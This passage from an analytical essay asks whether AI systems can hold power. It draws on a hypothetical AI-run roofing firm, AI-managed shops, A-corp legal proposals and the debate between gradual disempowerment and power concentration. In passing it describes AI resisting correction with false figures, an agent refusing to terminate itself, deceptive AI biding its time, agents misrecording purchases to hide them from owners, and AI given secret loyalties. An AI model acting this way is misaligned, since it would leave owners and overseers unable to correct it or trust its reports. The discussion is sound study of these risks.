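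Resistance to correction is the most direct evidence, because Weber defined power by an actor's ability to carry out his will despite resistance. *Artificial intelligence and agency*, drawing on Michel Foucault, even argues that AI systems will enter relations of power as agents by disobeying. But disobedience can also result from a malfunction, as when a system ignores a new loss limit because it failed to load it. Resistance in the relevant sense would depend on the system's goals. For example, the system might comply with changes that left its goal alone but give false figures to avoid a change that would replace it. Researchers would also have to check that nobody had told it to protect its goal at all costs, since it might then only be following instructions.

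A system can be hard to correct even if it doesn't resist correction. If the lender has dismissed all its loan officers, it needs the system to keep lending, just as it needs electricity. This dependence gives the system's decisions more weight, and a system with suitable goals might exploit it, but the dependence alone is no evidence that the system has any goals.

A lack of resistance does not prove that a system has no power either. Most managers hold power that others could take away, and a system that always accepted correction could still decide thousands of applications before anyone thought of correcting it. But if the executives can see what the system is doing, know how to change it and could easily do so, it decides Omar's case only as long as they let it, much like a commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will.

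## Organizations staffed or run by AI

The lender that refused Omar a loan had replaced its loan officers with an AI system but kept its executives. Other firms could give their executives' work to AI too. They would then be AI-staffed organizations, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, regardless of who owns the organization. Such firms seem to be a problem for the reductive account, because each time a person leaves, there are fewer members whose power could explain the firm's power.

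Suppose Helen's roofing firm goes through three stages. At first, she and her colleagues make the decisions with help from AI agents. Later, the agents choose which jobs to bid for, set the prices and hire subcontractors, and Helen approves what they propose. Finally, Helen retires and nobody replaces her. The only people left are two sisters who own the firm and read a short report every quarter. Subcontractors do the roofing throughout, so the firm needs no roofers on its staff.

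### From deciding to approving

At the first stage, AI changes little about who holds power. On the reductive account, Helen and her colleagues still hold all of it, and AI lets them do more with it. On the non-reductive view, the firm has power of its own only if its procedures can produce judgements that differ from its members', as was true before it used AI. A structural theorist would add that the firm may have to use AI agents once its competitors do. The agents could already have some power, however, if they are agents in List and Pettit's sense. If Helen always picks from three slate suppliers that an agent has listed, the agent sets her agenda, and Moen's work on voting shows how much an agenda can affect the outcome.

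At the second stage, a tender goes out only if an agent proposes it and Helen approves it. On Coleman's measures, this is a committee of two that must agree. Only one of the four possible combinations of votes sends out a tender, so Helen and the agent each have a power to prevent action of 1 and a power to initiate action of 1/3. If Helen could still write and send a tender alone, her power to initiate would be 1 and the agent would have no power. By keeping only a veto, she has lost two thirds of her power to initiate. Her loss is the same whether or not the agent counts as a voter, which someone who denies that it has goals would dispute.

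Helen's veto also depends on what she knows. If the agents propose 300 tenders a day, she will see only a summary of each, with little more than a price and a date. She can tell the agents to avoid roofs containing asbestos, but if the summaries never mention asbestos, she cannot check that they comply. She then has reliable power over how many tenders the firm sends, but much less over which roofs it works on. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that monitoring and incentives, the usual remedies when one person acts for another, may not work well on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions or keep up with their speed and scale.

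In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would take over public procurement and rid it of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's public services website, and the state's information agency had built it with Microsoft's help. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person was still legally responsible for what it did. Three months later, prosecutors had the agency's director put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, people remain involved in procurement if officials build and maintain the AI minister and decide what information it can access.

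### Shops with AI managers

The best-documented attempts to let AI run a whole business are small shops. Anthropic set one up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, and described it in *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran the shop. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In a second phase, with newer models, better software and stricter procedures, it largely stopped having loss-making weeks and added vending machines in New York and London.

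Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to make it less generous. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of its chief executive. It lists procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, among the changes that helped most. The organization's rules may therefore have mattered more than the individual in charge, which would support the non-reductive view. The evidence is weak, however, because the models improved during the same period, and because Seymour and Claudius were the same model and shared many faults.

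People could always overrule both of them. Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, Claudius became confused and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project took back control and gave the position to Seymour, as they had planned. Means defined control as the power to choose a company's directors, and by that standard the overseers had control.

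Andon Labs opened a larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the lab signed a three-year lease, gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and Luna its "Owner". Luna's post in *On Running a Real Business* lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved first, and adds that if the store fails, the failure will be Luna's. Legally, though, Luna owned nothing, and the lab held the lease, employed the staff and would bear any loss.

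In August, newspapers reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until people at the lab told it to search its records and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to a dismissal only after further prompting. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If they had favoured keeping the worker, the worker would have stayed. It is much less clear that Luna's preference made a difference, since its first recommendation did not decide the outcome.

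Luna had more say over daily routine. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna tightened the phone rules after a security camera showed an employee on the phone during a quiet hour. But rules give a manager power only if people follow them, and one employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity".

Andon Labs also put an AI manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was on setup,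 but sales did not increase much. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. That description fits the ordering of stock but not the dismissal, and a shop that cannot cover its costs stays open only as long as its owner is willing to pay. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg 2026), Petersson estimates that AI could run a vending business now, something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. Luna's losses are weak evidence of what AI can do, because it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stronger models have since come out.

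Lichtenberg also describes a test in which a journalist asked another of the lab's agents, Vendo, to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and Vendo refused. This is weak evidence of resistance to correction, because a human shop manager would also refuse if a customer asked them to resign. A refusal to obey Andon Labs would have been much stronger evidence.

### When only the owners are left

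At the third stage, the sisters own the roofing firm and the agents do everything else. If only human beings can hold power, whatever power the firm has must belong to the sisters. That conclusion is plausible as long as they can rewrite the agents' goals, replace the agents or close the firm. They will never hear about decisions such as which subcontractor gets a job, but an absentee landlord also has power over many things he leaves to others. The conclusion becomes less plausible if nobody outside the firm understands its records and any change would probably bankrupt it, because the sisters could then destroy the firm but not direct it.

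If any single agent can hold power, the power of a firm without human staff may be easier to reduce to that of its members than an ordinary firm's. Where one AI system decides every question, the firm resembles one whose founder decides everything, and its power is the system's power within the limits the owners set. The reductive account still applies without human staff, but the members it refers to are mostly no longer human.

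On the non-reductive view, a firm staffed by AI agents could still have power of its own, because List and Pettit's proof about majorities does not depend on the voters being human. Suppose one agent decides whether a roof is safe to work on, another decides whether the job would pay, and the firm bids only if both say yes. Either agent might itself favour a bid that the firm's procedure rules out, or oppose one that it requires. Copies of one model with the same records would rarely disagree in this way, so a firm of such copies has a weaker claim to power of its own.

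| View | AI assists | AI proposes, Helen approves | AI decides, the sisters own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only human beings hold power | Helen and her colleagues | Helen, over what she can check, and the owners | The sisters, as far as they can redirect the firm |
| Any single agent can hold power | The same people, and perhaps the agents that list their options | Helen, the owners and the agents | The agents, within limits the sisters set |
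| Some organizations hold power of their own | The firm, if its procedures yield judgements its members do not share | The firm, on the same condition | The firm, on the same condition, even if all the judgements come from AI |
| Some power has no holder | Nobody, over what competition forces on every roofing firm | Nobody, over the same matters | Nobody, over the same matters |

### A company without members

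The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in a series of articles from 2014 onwards that a company run by software could continue even without owners. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose members write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member, under an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides. She transfers money and the software to the company, then resigns. A model statute that many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can override. On this reading, the company would go on owning property and signing contracts without any members.

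Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, replied that Bayern misreads the statutes and that existing law does not give software this status. Bayern's fallback is to set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other. Each would then have a member, but no person would belong to either. Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control a company and found the consequences alarming. He expected such companies to do best at crime, because they would have nobody to imprison. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because officials often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a more permissive jurisdiction.

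A company without members would be the hardest case for the reductive account, because its power could not be reduced to any member's. Suppose such a company, run by software, buys a house and evicts the tenants. Judges and bailiffs would make the eviction possible, but that would not make the power theirs, just as the sheriff who helped Steinbeck's bank did not hold the bank's power. A reductionist could say that the software holds the power, if the software is an agent. If it only follows a fixed rule, such as evicting anyone two months behind on the rent, the eviction is more like the execution of a will, because the founder held the power when she wrote the rule and nobody holds it now.

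### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that AI systems would run but people would have to own. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The proposal is meant to address the difficulty of telling AI systems apart. An agent may make seventeen copies of itself, consult another developer's model and delete the copies within the hour, so someone it harms may be unable to find out which system did it or who should answer for it.

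An A-corp would act through a digital key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited tokens to other agents. In the roofing firm, one agent's token might let it ask for quotations, and another's might let it spend up to $100. Suppliers and banks would check the token without needing to know which agent was using it. Any act carried out with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's own, so the company could not escape a debt by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. A registry would tie each A-corp to identified human owners. These owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud.

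Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps would make AI agents more coherent. Every goal takes resources, above all computing power, and an A-corp's manager would put its resources at risk by giving authority to an agent with different aims. Managers would therefore delegate carefully, and badly organized A-corps would run out of money. The survivors would pursue stable goals and respond to fines. If this is right, giving a collection of AI systems legal personality would help turn it into a group agent. But ordinary companies face the same pressures, and some last for decades despite unclear aims and conflict between departments.

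Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that they treat machines as human by saying that they need only predict behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system feels anything when it loses money. They also consider the worry that a deceptive AI system could behave well while it built up an A-corp's wealth, then turn on people. They answer that courts could see the assets and confiscate them, that lawful profits would make a betrayal less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to prevent one. These answers are reassuring while courts can still overpower the system, but a deceptive system could wait until they no longer can.

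The remaining objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will produce large gains with or without A-corps, that governments could tax and redistribute an A-corp's wealth, and that people would still have the vote. On the separate question of who would run the companies, they concede in a footnote that an owner who disliked her AI manager's aims could withdraw all the money and dissolve the A-corp. As long as she can do that, the manager has its powers only with her permission.

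### Why some lawyers want a person behind every AI system

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed their status. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personality but should not do so now. A company consists of people, so investigators can eventually trace its decisions to some of them, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand its behaviour. Legal personality would let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, even though the car has no assets.

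Air Canada tried a version of this defence in a 2024 case described by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer, and lost. Blycha and colleagues want governments to register AI systems as legal objects, each linked to at least one identified legal person. They point out that current software can show that an agent had permission to use an account, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. Their rule would not always identify a human being, however, because a legal person can be a company.

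Some American legislators want to ban AI systems from running companies. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and prevent them from owning property or serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. Delaware already requires corporate directors to be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee, however, recognize organizations that govern themselves partly through software, and Arbel and colleagues consider A-corps a modest step from there. A ban like Ohio's would settle who has to answer for a firm's decisions, but not who makes them. The roofing firm, for example, could comply by giving one of the sisters the title of manager and changing nothing else.

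### What striking a company off the register would change

Legal personality can hide the people who hold power, or it can give an organization's agents powers they would otherwise lack. If Chesterman's self-driving car lost its legal personality, it would drive exactly as before, and the only loser would be its manufacturer, which could no longer blame the car. If an A-corp lost its legal personality, its agents could no longer sign contracts or pay subcontractors unless another legal person let them use its name.

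Legal personality does not make something an agent. Alexander and colleagues distinguish natural persons, whom the law recognizes, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates. Creating a fictional person does not give it goals. When a legislature makes a river a person, they argue, the legal person is really an organization of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river can do no more than it could before. Luna has no legal personality, yet it set prices and hired staff because Andon Labs let it use the lab's money and name. Legal personality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for holding some power, though an AI system does have to be an agent.

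The same registration might also do two of these things at once, giving an A-corp's agents real powers while shielding whoever profits from them. The registry should make this harder, but American practice has recently moved towards less disclosure. Many states let people form an LLC without naming its owners, and since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting who owns them. Even a complete register could mislead. If the sisters put their shares in the name of a cousin who has never seen the accounts and does as they ask, a court will know whom to summon, but the cousin will answer for decisions he had no power to change.

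## Whether AI disempowerment is really power concentration among people

When AI agents run the roofing firm and two sisters own it, one could say either that the sisters now hold the firm's power or that people have lost it. Both descriptions could also apply to whole societies. If AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, most people will probably have less influence than they have now. Writers on AI risk disagree about where that influence will go. Some expect power concentration, in which a few people gain power, such as the owners of AI companies and the heads of powerful governments. Others think those people could eventually lose power too, through gradual disempowerment.

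### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People partly secure this on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible cause may matter more: these institutions cannot run without people.

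In one of their examples, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, transport workers and baristas all work for pay, and she can afford it because she does work that somebody needs. Labour has earned about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work, most income will no longer go to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what workers want.

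Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would not need to keep its citizens content for revenue or enforcement. Ideologies have also depended on people, since one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could spread an ideology without people, it might survive however much it harmed them.

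People could lose power to AI systems even if no AI system plots against them. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and firms that grow rich by replacing people can use their money to shift laws and opinions in favour of further replacement. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

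This is a convincing account of how ordinary people could lose leverage, but it leaves open who would gain it. Kulveit and colleagues note that other writers worry about a small group of humans gaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also write that much power might be "effectively handed over to AI systems", because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and because some systems might in effect own themselves.

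### The people who would still own everything

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* about workers and voters but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he points out that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left.

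Officials would keep their positions as well. Davidson thinks a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important states, and he asks why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. Truthful AI advisers could warn these people, who could probably cooperate because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. He therefore expects "gradual power concentration", in which the people at the top can gain power without seizing it, by letting markets make everyone else unnecessary.

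Davidson's argument assumes that AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers or users give it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough and gives no calculation, so his ranking of the dangers is more informative than the number.

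The estimate also depends on what "solved" means. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit writes that everyone could lose power even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He would agree with Davidson only if alignment meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson answered that, given even the modest kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power, even to AI that is aligned to its users and developers.

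Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and they adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing. To stay competitive, each customer has to use systems that return a little value to her and divert over 99 percent to the systems' own ends. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but the AI in it is misaligned. To get the same result from AI that companies could have aligned, he had to suppose that the companies stopped offering truthful models, perhaps even to their own staff. He thought this unlikely, because employees would have strong reasons to want truthful models.

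### Taxes in the king's name

Kulveit's more basic objection is that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from organizations that collected customs for the Crown in about the thirteenth century. The monarch then had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money. The authority still bears the monarch's title, but the monarch now has almost no say in what people pay or how the money is spent.

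Kulveit expects the AI systems inside an institution to serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. If the American government's systems served the government, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asks why officials would not see the danger and change the systems' goals, and why a system that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. It might well pursue them, but a government can protect people while leaving them no decisions to make.

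Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their powers peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, after which British monarchs had good reason to give way without a fight. On this reading, the history resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one. The example still supports part of Kulveit's claim, because it shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. But the British monarch's power went mostly to other people, so the example does not show that power can pass to something other than people.

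Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because every feedback in their account makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process. This counts against Davidson's forecast too. Workers who expect to become unnecessary have a reason to strike while employers still need them, so owners may not be able to rely on markets alone.

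People at the top might also give up their power knowingly. Another of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, imagines leaders accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. The more people accept such deals, the harder it is for others to compete without one. Davidson thinks this story involves misalignment, since a leader could instead hand over power to AI that represented her interests. The author disagrees, because the leader is choosing between short-term and long-term advantages, and no adviser can remove that choice. This seems right, but the story works only if the more faithful AI is worse at winning, and how much worse it would be is an empirical question.

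### Shareholders and what they know

After the paper appeared, a critic told its authors that people would still own the capital, know what their AI systems were doing and be able to redirect them. One of the authors replied that this is hardly true even now. He had very little idea what his own shares were doing, and he had the impression that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. He also expected much of the harm to come from competition. An executive who finds her company doing something harmful can shut down a department, but she can't easily stop the practice if every competitor is doing it too.

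The critic accepted the point about ignorance but replied that companies still mostly serve their shareholders' interests. He expected that if AI ran companies, shareholders would receive most of the surplus and spend it as they liked, whether on funding art or on filling the world with happy lizards. He could not see what else would have to go wrong for everyone to lose. He asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, in which the power ended up with AI systems whose values no human endorsed.

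He is right that owners can grow rich from a business they know nothing about, as many of Berle and Means's shareholders did. But benefiting from a company's surplus is not the same as having power over the company. His shareholders would have power over whatever they bought with the money, but perhaps none over how the companies made it.

### Landowners in an age of factories

Kulveit also doubts that owners could keep their share of a fast-changing economy by investing in all of it. People who share this doubt often mention the European aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and much of the political power, so they should have been very well placed to own the factories and railways too. Within a century or two, they were a minor force in most industrial countries, sometimes after a revolution and sometimes peacefully.

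Part of the explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. A landlord knew what a field could yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it. He did not know what a cotton mill there would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the profit and built another mill. Such losses compound. If the old owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1 percent in each round of investment, it halves after 69 rounds. If it shrinks by half each round, about 3 percent of the original share remains after five.

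Few descendants of the millions of nobles in eighteenth-century Europe live on rent from land. Some people object that many aristocratic families are still very rich, but this is true only of those whose names we remember. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that factory owners worked for themselves, whereas an aligned AI system would work for its owner. If aristocrats had also had the loyal service of industrialists and workers in proportion to their share of the capital, they would probably have kept their position.

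The money people lose also has to go to somebody. When a landlord charged too little, another person kept the difference. An AI system could keep it only if it had money of its own, or spent its owner's money on its own aims. Otherwise the gains would go to the people with better systems, creating a new set of rich people.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that most people do not regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, and asks whether a peaceful decline in humanity's relative power might also be acceptable. His question presupposes that humanity would lose relative power.

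### Routes to rule by a few

The most detailed account of how power could become concentrated among a few people is 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Davidson's colleague Rose Hadshar (2025). She expects this mainly because a small group with enough AI workers could carry out projects that most people would have refused to join. Large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

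Hadshar describes several routes to concentrated power, which she thinks are most dangerous in combination. People might seize power, for example by giving military AI systems a secret loyalty to one person, which later versions inherit. Some might become so rich that governments depend on them. Or most people might become unable to understand what is happening, perhaps because the AI advisers they rely on are biased towards the companies that built them.

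The economic route resembles the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Hadshar compares it to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or diamonds to neglect their citizens. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, which may mean that strong institutions protect a country. But we may learn little from Norway about a country that gets nearly all its revenue from one source. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar estimates that oil supplies only about 30 percent of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70 percent in the Gulf states. She expects nearly all revenue to eventually come from AI.

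Hadshar does not expect Americans to lose the vote. In the future she describes, elections continue and candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, while a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment. Voters might be comfortable, but unlike workers, who can withhold their labor, they would have nothing to withhold. So Hadshar and Kulveit largely agree about what could happen to most people, but still disagree about the few at the top.

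### Two premises behind the redescription

Anyone who wants to redescribe all AI disempowerment as concentration among people needs two premises. One is that only humans hold power, so that whatever an AI system does must reflect some person's power. The other is that formal title gives effective control, so that owning a company or heading a government means being able to direct it. Together they imply that however much work AI takes over, the power stays with owners and officials. (Whether it is concentrated also depends on how many owners there are. If everyone held equal shares in every AI company, the same premises would imply that power was widely spread.)

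| | Title gives effective control | Title does not give effective control |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans hold power | Owners and officials hold it | Other people hold it, or nobody does |
| AI systems can hold power too | Owners and officials hold it, and AI systems hold some with their permission | AI systems hold it, or other people do, or nobody does |

If AI systems can hold power but legal ownership still gives control, then describing AI disempowerment as power concentration among people is mostly right but incomplete. An AI managing a company would have power over the company's suppliers, much as a human manager does, but the owners could take that power away.

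The consequences are greater if owners cannot direct their companies. Even if only humans hold power, it does not follow that some other person is in control, because the power may have no holder, as structural theorists think happens in markets. People would then have lost power without anybody gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that humans can lose it through disruption alone, without AI gaining control of anything.

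Even if formal authority does not give officials control, power may still be concentrated among people. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, an American council oversees all the country's AI development, using systems built by a company called Apex AI. The systems quietly favour Apex, and when the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, they produce economic forecasts that defeat the proposal. Apex's executives therefore have control even though the president holds the office.

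The premise about title therefore matters more than the premise about humans. Davidson barely needs the claim that only humans hold power, because his case depends on the factual prediction that owners and leaders will be able to get what they want from their AI. The claim about humans alone could rule out AI systems as holders of power by definition, but it would not show that any person was in charge.

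### A firm that people own and AI runs

Suppose the sisters' roofing firm grows until it repairs half the roofs in the country. The sisters still own every share, AI agents still make every decision, and the agents spend most of the profit on computers. We can judge whether the sisters have become very powerful by asking who can stop the firm, who gains from it and whose aims explain what it does.

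The sisters have the legal right to stop it, but by Chin and colleagues' account, control requires more than that. Someone in control must be able to set and change goals, and she needs accurate information, the means to act on it, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit hers. The sisters' shares entitle them to set goals. But their information comes from a short quarterly report that the agents write, and whether the agents' goals fit theirs depends on how the agents work, not on who owns the shares.

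If the sisters order the agents to stop buying computers and the purchases end that week, the sisters are in control. If the agents comply but the firm then loses its customers to competitors, the sisters can stop their own firm but not others like it. If the agents keep buying computers and record them as roofing equipment, the sisters may need help from a court and a bank even to close the firm.

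Who gains is easier to observe, but it is weaker evidence of who holds power. The sisters might receive enormous dividends and still resemble the child in Means's example, who owns a business that a guardian runs. Receiving no dividends would not show that they lack power, because they may prefer to let the firm grow and be richer later. If they asked for the money and could never get it, that would be stronger evidence.

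To learn whose aims explain the firm's conduct, one would have to see what happened when the sisters' aims differed from the agents'. If the sisters came to want a small local firm and it shrank, their wishes would explain its size. If it kept growing because the agents still had the goal of growth, it would be more plausible that the agents held the power, provided they are agents in List and Pettit's sense. If every roofing firm bought the same computers regardless of its owners' or agents' aims, competition would be the best explanation and nobody would hold the power.

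The agents might also have shaped what the sisters want. Kulveit believes that anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. If the agents praised growth in the quarterly reports for years, until the sisters could imagine nothing else, the firm would grow because the sisters favoured it. By Abizadeh's test the sisters would have power over the firm, but the agents would have some power over the sisters. Davidson answers the general worry by saying that people will own the AI systems that produce culture and can therefore control this influence too. This again assumes that ownership gives control.

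If the sisters gain from the firm, can redirect it, and see it follow their aims, then the firm's power is theirs, and it is accurate to call this concentration of power. If they only receive the money, they are rich but don't control the firm, and their shares alone should not put them on a list of the country's most powerful people.

### Evidence that would separate the descriptions

Hadshar and Kulveit would both expect many of the changes that people are likely to notice, such as falling wages, rising returns to capital and a government that relies on AI companies for revenue. Growing fortunes at the top would not show which of them is right either, because people can get richer while becoming relatively disempowered.

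Disputes between owners and their systems would be more useful evidence. If owners regularly gave expensive orders, such as to give up a profitable market, and the systems carried them out, that would support Davidson. It would support Kulveit if the orders regularly had no effect, or if owners stopped giving them because no firm that obeyed could survive. Sales of companies would also be evidence, because owners probably control a company if its conduct changes when the owner does, and probably don't if it behaves the same under a pension fund, a billionaire and a foreign state.

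Looking at where money is spent would also help distinguish the two explanations. If power is concentrating among people, a growing share of the economy should serve the purposes of a few people, however strange. If AI systems or competition have taken over, a growing share should go to activities that no owner chose and that owners would stop if they could, such as the vast calculations towards "human-irrelevant goals" that Kulveit and colleagues imagine.

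Davidson's view makes an unusually clear prediction about the leaders of governments and AI companies. If they receive a credible warning that they are about to lose control, they should manage to agree on a way to keep it. If they understood the warning and wanted to act, but each kept going because the others did, that would count against his argument. If they ignored it because their AI advisers had misled them, we would need to know whether someone had arranged this. It would be a case of power concentration if the advisers had secret loyalties of the kind Hadshar describes, but not if they had only learned to please their users.

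### Different remedies

In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her article, Hadshar reports that some people see little point in distinguishing a takeover by humans from one by AI, arguing that most takeovers would involve both and that either would destroy most of the value of the future. But 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment as separate problems, and there are practical reasons for keeping them separate.

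To prevent power concentration, Hadshar suggests training AI systems to obey the law, checking them for secret loyalties and giving many groups access to the best models. These measures make it harder for one group to use AI against everyone else, but they would do less for owners who have lost control of their own firms. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure and protect the influence people still have. Given the competition they describe, rivals would also have to agree on limits to what they delegate to AI.

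Some remedies for AI disempowerment could worsen power concentration, and vice versa. Merging competing AI projects would reduce the pressure to hand decisions to machines, but it would give whoever ran the merged project a dominant position. Giving many companies equally good AI would spread power among them, but it might make them compete harder. Hadshar notes that people who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on AI they fear could turn on them. Successful alignment would help owners keep control of their systems, but it would also remove that fear.

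Davidson suggests that governments tax AI, give everyone some of the money and require them to invest it and live on the returns. If legal ownership gives control, this would spread power as well as income. Otherwise, people would get income from companies none of them could direct. They would also depend on the state to enforce their claims. Davidson replies that property has always depended on the state, but losing it would be more dangerous than it is now, because someone who loses her savings today can usually still work.

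Which description we use also affects when to act. Davidson thinks work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait, since people will understand it better once it begins and will have AI to help them, whereas a coup may leave no time to respond. Hadshar worries that people could lose the ability to understand their situation fairly early. The sisters could wait for signs of trouble if someone independent inspected the firm, but at present they would have to find those signs in a report the agents write.
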